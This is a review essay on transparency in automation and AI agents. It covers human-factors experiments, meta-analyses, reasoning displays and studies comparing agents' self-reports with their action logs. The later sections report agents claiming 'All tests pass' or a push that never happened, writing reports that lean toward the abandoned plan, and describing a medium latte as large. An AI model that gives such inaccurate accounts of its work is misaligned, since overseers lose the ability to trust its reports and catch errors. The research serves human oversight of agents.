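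Fuller displays might even save effort. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that operators who can read a fact on the screen don't have to keep it in memory. They call this a potential "free lunch" because people would keep the benefits of automation and still understand it well enough to step in.

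Explanations take time to read, and a person reading one isn't watching the process. In 2021 Bond, a human-factors researcher, reported an experiment with three levels of transparency in a fishing task. Fuller displays didn't improve performance or awareness of the situation, and participants became overwhelmed as the amount of information grew.

A fluent explanation can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations with no useful content still influenced how much people trusted a system. Whether showing reasons helps therefore depends largely on whether people use them to test a recommendation or take their mere presence as a sign that it is sound.

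### The three levels of the SAT model

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation-awareness Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information an agent could show into three levels. The model follows Mica Endsley's theory that people understand a situation by perceiving its elements, working out what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the levels and the first experiments on them.

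| Level | What the display shows | A route planner for a convoy | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and proposed action | "Change to convoy path recommended" | "Move 212 files to the archive" |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the action | "Activity in area: Dense Fog" | "These files were last modified more than 730 days ago" |
| 3 | The outcome the agent expects, and how uncertain it is | "The new route should save 20 minutes, unless the fog clears" | "No invoices more than two years old will remain" |

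The first two convoy messages come from an experiment that Bhaskara reviews, and the other entries are invented. Displays usually add each level to the ones below it, but Chen and colleagues did not think all three were always necessary. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

An explanation can contain the same misunderstanding as the action it explains. In the invoice example, a careful reader could find the mistake at Level 2 by comparing the reason with the instruction. Level 3 would make things worse, because the agent treated a file's date as the invoice's date and so would also wrongly predict that no old invoices would remain.

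The most encouraging early results come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes in detail. Participants directed uncrewed vehicles on missions and chose between the agent's preferred plan and an alternative. Bhaskara gives most of the rates directly, and the others can be calculated from the increases she reports.

| What participants saw | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
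|---|---|---|
| The basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the agent's reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and what the agent was unsure about | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped people judge both good and bad recommendations. Statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", made little difference when the recommendation was good but helped people reject bad ones. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a heavier workload.

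Another experiment, by Wright and colleagues, produced a different pattern. Participants who saw the convoy planner's reasons accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. When the display also gave the age of the report behind each recommendation, the benefit disappeared. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may make people complacent. But the extra line contained only a few words, and Wright and colleagues thought it had made the recommendation ambiguous. If a report of fog is an hour old, the reader has to guess whether the fog is still there. Stating what the agent doesn't know may be more useful than giving a fact the reader has to interpret.

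Levels are hard to compare across experiments because designers interpret them differently. In Mercado's experiment the third display added uncertainty, in others it added predicted outcomes, and in Wright's it added the age of a report, which isn't a prediction. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of information at different levels even within single displays. They consider it premature to accept the model as validated. It is still a useful checklist of what a display could include, but designers can't use it to decide how much to include.

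### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

Most transparency experiments test students on simplified tasks. But *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, a complete working copy of a nuclear control room.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It included controllers, which keep a reading near its target, and interlocks, which block an action when conditions make it unsafe. Both can affect equipment without an operator noticing. The fuller displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, and separate displays gave more detail about controllers and automatic programs. Crews also received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing.

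In the third experiment, an automated system carried out the procedure for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored the system and stepped in when something interrupted it. Two additional displays showed which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, the system's past and current activities, and the actions still to come. Crews without these displays had to work out the system's progress from the plant's readings.

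The measures and results below come from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues.

| Measure | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Automated procedure (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | Self-ratings improved in experiment 2 only | No difference on a test of how well crews followed the process |
| Workload | Tasks seemed less complex | No difference |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
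| Detection of abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Checks of system information | No result given | Fewer |

Self-rated awareness may have differed between the first two experiments because of what the crews heard. Feedback in the first covered only what had failed, whereas ratings improved in the second when the spoken feedback also included why. But van de Merwe and colleagues note that this rating scale may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence.

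Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the split to the kind of automation. They argue that transparency can compensate for automation's hidden influence on individual components, but they warn designers not to assume that it does the same for agents that take over whole procedures.

The third experiment changed several other things too, so the type of automation may not be the whole explanation. The crews had gone from running the plant to watching an agent run it, and experiments on degrees of automation have found that people tend to be less aware of a situation when automation does more. The new information also appeared on separate screens from the readings it concerned. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that integrating the two matters, although the component experiments also used some separate displays.

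Crews may have checked less because seeing a step marked as complete on the agent's display made them feel less need to confirm it on the plant's own instruments. This would explain why they missed abnormal readings, but they could also have missed them because they were busy reading the new screens. A reviewer who sees "archived 212 files" in a list of completed actions might similarly decide not to open the folder.

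### Why the reviews disagree

Three teams have combined the research on transparency and reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed experiments from 2000 to early 2021 in safety-critical fields, screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. More than half concerned military tasks, and about half used the SAT model. The review found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it.

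*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on a much larger set of 81 studies. Later researchers cite it, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is much more sceptical. She included only experiments that assigned conditions at random, put participants in uncertain situations where they were vulnerable to mistakes, and compared displays in one of several ways she defined beforehand. Forty-six qualified, of which 30 measured task performance. One of her analyses combined ten experiments that added a single type of information to a display. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that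 one cannot conclude from these ten that transparency improves performance on average.

| | van de Merwe and colleagues | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 17 | 81 | 46 eligible; 10 in the analysis of performance |
| How they grouped the studies | By what participants had to do | Rajabiyazdi lists the basis as "not specified" | By how many types of information a display added |
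| Outcomes | Awareness, workload and performance | Awareness, workload, performance and trust | Performance |
| Method | Narrative | Partly statistical | Statistical |

The inclusion rules explain some of the disagreement. Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted any comparison between more and less transparent displays, including ones that added reasons, predictions and uncertainty together. Rajabiyazdi's ten experiments each added one type of information, which could easily have a smaller effect. Sargent and colleagues included more than four times as many studies as van de Merwe and colleagues, so they could detect a smaller average benefit, but a larger collection may also mix experiments that have little in common.

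The tasks also differ. When people have to accept or reject a proposal, the reasons for it are directly relevant to their choice. In six of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants only monitored the automation and never had to correct it, so understanding it better could rarely change what they did. An average across both kinds of task depends partly on how many of each it includes.

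Finally, the reviews cover different outcomes. Van de Merwe and colleagues found an overall trend across awareness, workload and performance, so an experiment that improved awareness but not performance could still support it. Their summary marks each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect, without giving its size. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used people without expertise in the task. Summaries of even the nuclear experiments differ. One later paper lists them among studies of experts that generally support transparency, a description that fits two of the three.

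Rajabiyazdi also asks what a designer can expect when adding transparency to a new system. A meta-analysis can answer this with a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of the next comparable system will probably fall:

prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ² measures how much the true effect varies from one system to another, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Suppose ten experiments have an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with SE = 0.15 and τ = 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The average is then probably between 0.01 and 0.59, so transparency seems to help overall. But the prediction interval runs from −0.69 to 1.29, so transparency could do considerable harm in the next system. Transparency can therefore help on average even when it is uncertain whether a particular display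 will help.

Rajabiyazdi's result is also not evidence that transparency has no effect, since ten experiments may be too few to detect a modest one. When she presented the work, she had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, and some papers lacked the data she needed. Her own experiment is consistent with her scepticism. Twenty-four chemical engineering students used a decision aid to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. They saw a graph of how much each sensor reading had influenced the aid's decision, the aid's decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that showing the rationale improved their performance, trust, reliance or workload.

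Research since the reviews has been just as mixed. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance, but not workload, when people supervised automatic collision avoidance on ships. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments on a simpler version of the same task. Participants did better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of a situation the aid considered, but seeing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help them. An explanation people read once before starting may therefore be more useful than one they have to read for every decision.

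### Extra information, with and without a recommendation

When an aid gives both a recommendation and its reasons, it is hard to tell which one influences people. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separates the two. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount. Everyone completed some missions with recommendations and some without. The information and the recommendations were both sometimes inaccurate.

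Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but less able to tell whether the system's information was correct. Extra information also sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and increased trust, but it significantly improved accuracy only when people also had a recommendation.

Without a recommendation, participants appeared to scrutinise the information more closely, perhaps because they needed it more. This extra scrutiny did not significantly improve their choices, and removing the recommendation also took away whatever help it gave them.

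*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows in more detail where the benefit comes from. In this experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions with a decision aid that was right 75% of the time. The simpler display showed the importance of features such as fuel use and travel time. The fuller one added bar graphs showing which conditions, such as rain, the aid had taken into account and how it had adjusted each score.

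With the fuller display, participants accepted good advice more often, decided faster, trusted the aid more and reported less workload. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general. Their overall accuracy improved, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice, so the fuller display would make no difference for a reviewer whose main task is to catch mistakes.

Yet the fuller display contained evidence of every mistake. The rain symbol was missing above the relevant bar if the aid had overlooked the rain, and the wrong number appeared there if it had miscalculated the rain's effect. Participants had to compare the graph with the map to notice either problem, and they had at most 25 seconds per mission. A missing symbol is especially easy to overlook because nothing on the graph draws attention to it.

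This may explain why Mercado's participants did better at rejecting bad recommendations. In that experiment, the agent's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, so participants could rely on it to test the plan. In the 2024 experiment, the reasons contained the aid's errors, so people had to check the reasons as well. An AI agent that misunderstands an instruction will often repeat the misunderstanding in its explanation, so its user is more like the 131 students.

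### Ten reasoning problems and 559 people

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and many products show users all or part of it. To test the effect of showing this text, Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people in the United States to use a chatbot to help them solve ten logic problems modelled on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem but were free to disagree with it. The chatbot's answers to five of the ten problems were wrong.

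| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Contrary to their predictions, Fernandes and colleagues found that neither summaries nor full reasoning improved performance, and that summaries did not help people judge their own work. The summary group solved about as many problems as the answer-only group but trusted the chatbot significantly more. People shown the full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than either other group.

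All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but the full-reasoning group solved fewer than the others, so it overestimated its results the most. In every group, people's estimates had almost no relation to their actual scores (correlations of 0.10 or less). Confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the correct answer had the higher confidence rating about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

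The poor result for full reasoning is seriously confounded because the groups used different models. The answer-only and summary groups used GPT-5, which does not expose its complete reasoning, while the full-reasoning group used gpt-oss-20b, which does. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, so a less accurate assistant does not explain the result. But the models may still write differently. For example, one may make a wrong argument sound more convincing, or include so many false starts that readers can't follow its reasoning.

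A second difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues added so that people would think about the problem before seeing the chatbot's answer. People could also continue without pressing it, so someone might have misread a long argument that led to the correct choice and never seen the answer. The lower score could therefore come from the length of the reasoning, how the model wrote it, the delayed answer, or a combination of these.

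The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups is cleaner, since both used GPT-5 and saw the answer without pressing anything. But after every problem, the summary group also had to rate how useful the reasoning was and how well it agreed with the answer. Those questions could have affected how people felt about the chatbot. Sessions averaged 59 minutes with summaries and 43 with answers alone, and the questions probably account for some of that difference.

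In the experiment, adding a summary of the model's reasoning made people trust it more without helping them solve more problems. The experiment does not establish that long reasoning is worse than short reasoning, because no two groups differed only in length. A direct test would show one model's reasoning at several lengths and reveal the answer the same way each time.

### Reasoning text and a record of actions

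The problems in this experiment contained everything needed to solve them, so participants could ignore the chatbot and still find the right answer. Someone reviewing an agent's run can't work out from the instruction which files the agent opened or deleted. Hiding the actions may therefore remove the reviewer's only evidence of what happened, while hiding the reasoning removes one account of the work.

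Reasoning text is also less reliable than the log of tool calls. Fernandes and colleagues cite research showing that reasoning text can diverge from the computations that produced an answer, whereas the log doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did.

Results from logic problems are therefore a reason to be cautious about expecting reviewers to make better decisions when an agent's reasoning is shown prominently, but they are a poor argument for hiding its commands. The nuclear experiments are closer to the reviewer's situation because their displays showed what the automation was doing. A factual record doesn't always help, though, since crews in the third experiment detected fewer abnormal readings when they were given a list of the agent's activities.

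Reasoning text can still help a reviewer who compares it with the actions. Suppose the invoice agent had written "selecting invoices more than two years old" just before it ran the command. That sentence shows what the agent was trying to do, so the reviewer can check whether `-mtime +730` does it.

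## What summaries of an agent's run leave out

Many people who use agents read neither the reasoning nor the full log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who relied mostly on spot checks and rules of thumb. For these users, the agent's own report at the end of the run is often the main account of what it did.

The model that chose the invoice command also writes the report about it, so its mistake about the dates will probably appear there too. A self-report is therefore less independent than a reading from a pressure gauge, which is separate from the pump it measures and usually keeps working when the pump fails.

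Engineers also decide in advance what an instrument must show, so people can learn something from the absence of a signal. If a low-pressure alarm is quiet and the sensor works, the pressure isn't low. But if an agent's self-report doesn't mention a deletion, the agent may have deleted nothing, or it may have deleted something and not reported it.

Developers can influence how agents write these reports. According to Anthropic (2026), a "Concise" output style introduced in August makes Claude start with the result and skip the preamble. Such an instruction changes a report's style but doesn't specify which actions the report must mention.

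### How much of a run a self-report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared self-reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions. A language model split each report into separate claims, such as "I updated the config file". Software then matched each claim to at most one logged action. If the claim named a file or command, the software used simple rules to look for the first action that involved it. The model tried to match the remaining claims.

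Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim matches a different action, the report omits 1 − 4/59 = 0.932 of the actions. If one claim matches nothing, it omits 1 − 3/59 = 0.949, which is also the median omission across all sessions. The mean was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports on some short sessions covered a larger share of the log, which lowered the mean.

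A completely accurate report with four claims therefore can't score below 0.932 on a session of 59 actions. An accurate report would need at least 30 claims to score below 0.5, and many of them would be about opening files and searching text.

The matching method also counts more actions as omitted than a reader might. "I read the configuration files" counts as one action even if the agent read ten files. Only the last message of each session counted as the self-report, although sessions averaged about seven agent messages and some of the earlier ones may have described earlier work. However, the model tended to mark claims as supported where a person found no support, which could make omission look too low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their figure conservative for that reason, but the other two biases make omission look higher.

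They also tested how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log using F1, which here is:

F1 = 2 × correctly listed actions ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. Length again explains much of this. If the model lists four actions and gets all their types right, its score for a 59-action session is 8/63, or 0.127.

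No human readers took part, and the model had instructions not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A programmer who reads "fixed the login bug" would assume that the agent opened some files first, so a person might reconstruct more than the model did. But such assumptions help only with routine steps. They wouldn't reveal an unexpected deletion or which files the agent opened.

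### Whether reports omit the steps that matter

Suppose two reports on the same 59-action session each mention four actions. One mentions the deletion of a database table, and the other mentions the opening of a help file instead. Both have an omission of 0.932, since each leaves out 55 of the 59 actions, but only readers of the first would learn about the deletion.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not give a separate omission rate for consequential actions. They did search the logs for commands that are hard to reverse, so counting how many of those commands appear in the reports would be a useful next step.

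The closest evidence on serious errors comes from sessions in which developers later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The share of actions left out of the summary was 1.6 percentage points higher in those sessions (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5), or about one more action in a session of 59. Later edits are a poor measure of serious errors, because developers sometimes rewrite sound code for style and leave defects they haven't noticed.

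The study therefore gives good evidence that self-reports cover little of the log, but hardly any evidence about whether they omit the steps a reviewer most needs to know about.

### When the report follows the plan

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and their self-reports sometimes resembled the original plan more than the run. A reviewer who sees that the report matches the plan may therefore be wrongly reassured.

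For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and never runs the tests. Its report claims that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps appear in order in the plan, but only two appear in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this difference with a "repair index":

repair index = share of reported steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

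Here the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened, and a negative score means the opposite.

In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero and 38.7% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But the further a run departed from its plan, the more its report leaned toward the plan (a correlation of 0.55), even after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

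Part of this correlation may come from how the measures work. If an agent runs no commands, its log departs both from a plan that included running tests and from a report that mentions them, so one missing step affects both measures. The index is also coarse, because it uses only six types of action and most reports contain few claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that agents intend to mislead. But because the agent wrote both the plan and the report, agreement between them is weak evidence that it carried out the plan.

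### Three ways a summary can mislead

A summary can leave out an important step, report an outcome that nobody verified, or merge several steps in a way that hides an error. Each of these problems needs a different check.

| Problem | What the agent did | What it reported | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Deleted 30 files to make room, then archived the invoices | "Archived 212 invoices" | The deletion command in the log |
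| Unverified outcome | Selected files by modification date and didn't check the rest | "All invoices more than two years old are in the archive" | The dates on the remaining invoices |
| Merged steps | Added January and February totals in euros to a March total in dollars | "Added up the invoices for January to March" | The three monthly totals with their currencies |

Checking each claim in the summary won't reveal a missing step, because every claim may be true. The reviewer has to start from the log and look for important actions that the summary doesn't mention.

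Outcomes made up 32% of the claims in the coding sessions. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent never ran the tests, and the relevant part of the log showed only file reads and text searches of the test files. Another included the claim that the agent had pushed its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push command.

Such claims may still be true, since the user might have run the tests in another window, for example. But a reader of the report can't distinguish tests that passed from tests that nobody ran. Operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when a relief valve stuck open. A control-room light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed.

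It is unclear how often agents make unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 claims that the simple matching rules could not place, and found support in the log for 36. This sample left out the claims that were easiest to match, so it is weak evidence about self-reports in general.

The model that checked the same 99 claims found support for 66. It agreed with the hand coding on 55, or 56%, when chance alone would produce about 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was therefore:

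kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Most of the disagreements favoured the agent, as the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that had been rejected by hand and rejected only seven of the 36 that had been accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

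This is also a warning for anyone who wants to use a second model to check self-reports. The checker was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But some claims are hard for people to judge too. In an earlier round of hand coding that allowed "partial" support, 77% of judgements were "partial".

A summary that merges steps can be accurate and still mislead. For example, it may correctly state that the agent added up the invoices for January to March but leave out that they are in different currencies. The same can happen when an interface such as Magentic-UI folds a group of actions into one line. A count can look more precise without being easier to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found claims such as "modified 39 files" in sessions where the log showed only a few edits and a command that saved the changes.

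### Four croissants in a shopping cart

An interface can also hide actions that the log records. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a technology company to design and try out agents for ordering from a coffee chain's website. Participants could choose how much of the agent's activity to show on the page and in a chat panel beside it. The agents used a real account with payment details.

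One participant hid the previews of the agent's actions and their descriptions in the chat to avoid overloading the user. The agent then added four croissants to the cart, and the participant didn't notice. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the missing previews, which would have marked each button on the page before the agent clicked it.

Another participant showed only action names. When asked to recommend items with oat milk, the agent opened one menu category after another. The participant saw each action but could not work out the agent's overall strategy or tell whether it was doing the task properly.

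Showing everything caused other problems. One participant asked for the maximum information about each action and got far too much text. Participants had to follow the website and the chat at the same time, and seven of the 14 could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One reached the checkout expecting one item and found four. Seven participants paused the agent to process the information at their own pace.

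The croissant case shows that hiding actions can conceal a consequential mistake. The study can't establish how often previews would prevent such mistakes, because each participant chose their own design and Liang and colleagues did not compare the same task with and without previews. They describe their results as hypotheses for controlled studies to test.

The agent's own text did not always describe its actions accurately. In one run, a participant asked for a large latte. The agent added a medium one but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. The cart showed the mistake, but someone who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

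### The dispute over Claude Code's file counts

In early 2026, users of Claude Code objected to a display that showed lines such as "Read 4 files" instead of the names of the files the agent had read. Anthropic mentioned these collapsed groups in its 27 January release notes only to explain that their wording would now change from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finished. By 11 February, the complaints had reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where SOLAR_FIELDS and Robdel12 (2026) treated the change as part of a wider decline in the product.

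Other users explained what they had lost. One used the file names to see when the agent needed more context and to interrupt it. Another, a chief technology officer, wanted to check in the first few seconds that the agent had opened files from the right part of the business before he turned to other work. Several parts could have files with "payment" in their names. Several users asked what anyone could do with only a count.

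Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that agents now ran for much longer and could produce an overwhelming amount of output. He said Anthropic had tested the change internally for more than a month and that most users preferred it, but conceded that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

Anthropic had changed the existing "verbose" mode to show file paths, and a keyboard shortcut opened further details. Some users still objected because they expected a mode with that name to show much more than they wanted. Cherny agreed that Anthropic probably should have renamed it.

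Neither side offered evidence about whether file names help people catch mistakes. Anthropic published no results from its internal test in the discussion, and people who complain online may not be typical users. But the people complaining identified a specific loss. If a user asks an agent to fix refunds in an online shop, "Read payroll/refunds.py" suggests that the agent has opened the wrong file, while "Read 1 file" gives no sign of this and saves hardly any space. A count saves much more space for a search through 200 files, and few people would read every name.

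Anthropic also hid the model's thinking from the display because, Cherny said, most people don't look at it. One user objected that the thinking sometimes listed things the agent needed to look up but never did, and that seeing this had let him intervene.

On 17 February, Anthropic changed the collapsed groups to show the current file or search pattern while the agent was working on it. In January, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had shown each file's name while the agent was reading it and removed the name afterwards, which a user reported as a fault in the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*. This kind of display helps someone watching the run, but a user who comes back later has to open a more detailed view to learn which files the agent read.

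## Overviews that link to the underlying steps

A display can show "Read 4 files" and list the four names when the reader clicks on that line. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, turned this idea into a rule that interface designers still follow: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand".

Suppose a run has 300 steps in 12 stages. The overview lists the stages, zooming enlarges one of them, and filtering removes routine entries such as file reads. Clicking a step opens its full entry (details on demand). Magentic-UI's folded banners, AgentGUI's desks and VibeTrace's graph all work this way.

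The rule could save a lot of time. If a full entry takes half a minute to check, 300 entries take two and a half hours. Reading 12 summary lines at 10 seconds each and checking 10 full entries takes seven minutes. But this helps only if the faulty step is among those 10 entries.

Shneiderman called the rule only a starting point, and his list of what people do with a display also includes relating items to one another. Readers need to do this to find the error in the invoice example, because the command looks fine until they compare it with the instruction, which may be 140 steps away.

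### Why the reader may not know what to open

*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002) examines three descriptions of data overload. In the first, the screen is cluttered, so designers should show less. In the second, people have too much to do in the time available, so software should do some of the work. In the third, nobody can tell in advance which items will be informative.

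They consider the third problem the hardest because the meaning of an item depends on other items and on what the reader wants and expects. "Archived 212 files" is good news if there were 212 old invoices and bad news if there were 230. The line looks the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from its wording or colour whether to open it.

Showing details on demand mainly solves the clutter problem. Readers still have to guess which details matter, and a folded banner gives them less information to guess from than the full list did. They will open the right step quickly if they already suspect the dates are wrong, but without any suspicion they have no reason to open one step over another.

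Woods and colleagues propose that "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that people can pick out what matters only after the material has a meaningful structure. Designers should therefore arrange data around the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the work. For the invoices, a useful overview would list each file left in the folder beside the date printed on the invoice. An old date on that list would show the mistake without anyone opening the command. But a person or program first has to identify this list as useful.

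### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at the same time, as people might in ordinary use, and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
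|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. This is the failure rate of the person and the agent together, so it doesn't measure how many of the agent's errors people noticed. Some participants noticed a flaw and accepted it. One got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. Another saw that the agent had left the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway.

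The aquarium task shows how a small assumption can spoil a result. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits in a year. If the two-year-old gets in free, the calculation is:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − annual passes

With invented prices of $35 for an adult, $25 for the older child and $250 for the passes, the family saves $130. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. If it guessed $20 instead of $25, it would calculate a saving of $110, because the $5 error is repeated over four visits.

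Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer. The calculation contained other assumptions too. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

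With the invented prices, a $5 resident discount on each paid ticket would reduce the saving from $130 to $70. The agent's multiplication would be correct in every version, and $70, $110 and $130 are all believable answers. Several participants said they looked for problems only when the final result seemed wrong, which can't catch this kind of error.

The recipe errors were just as hard to notice. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent reached a page where the heading of an appetiser section was visible in the browser, but it never scrolled down to read the section. A reviewer would have had to realise that the agent should have scrolled, and a list of its actions would not show the missing step.

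### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three overviews by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph with underlined phrases. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. In all three, clicking an item opened the relevant screenshots with the important parts highlighted, and the full trace stayed available at the side.

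Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged an agent's finished answers to questions such as which gyms near a park offer classes before 7 a.m. They could mark an answer as correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to confirm it. Each display came with three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
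|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per question | 6 min 31 s | 6 min 30 s | 8 min 45 s |

The specification had the best accuracy but was the slowest overall. Participants using it went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the list hard to connect with what the agent had done, and one described the context as "very torn apart".

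The accuracy figures are weak evidence for ranking the displays, because each display had its own questions and some may have been easier. For example, one wrong answer in the specification group was that no gym near Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, met the conditions, which many people would doubt with any display. The scoring also differed, since "too little information" counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. The percentages match 9, 12 and 15 correct responses out of 23, so each step up the ranking is a difference of only three responses.

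Reviewing the agent's work took participants about as long as they expected the task itself to take. Before each question, they estimated how long they would need to do the task themselves, and the estimates averaged a little over seven minutes. A user who needs nearly nine minutes to check a seven-minute task gains little by delegating it. The comparison is rough, since the review times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, and the longest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes.

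On average, participants liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first because of its detail. That preference is reasonable if they expected to need details the overviews left out.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

People who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Another found it logical that the agent went to an organisation's website and opened its staff directory.

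This reasoning can catch a bad plan. If an agent looks up a museum's prices on a travel blog, the reader has good reason to be suspicious. But many errors happen while the agent carries out a sensible plan. A flowchart of the invoice run might read "find old invoices, move them to the archive, report the total". A careful clerk would take the same steps, but the agent made its mistake while finding the old invoices.

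A sensible process is good evidence only if wrong runs usually lack one. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks sensible in 95% of the correct runs and 80% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented. After seeing a sensible process, the reader should put the chance that the answer is right at:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

That is hardly better than the 50% they started with. A reader who takes a sensible-looking process as strong confirmation is assuming that wrong runs rarely look sensible.

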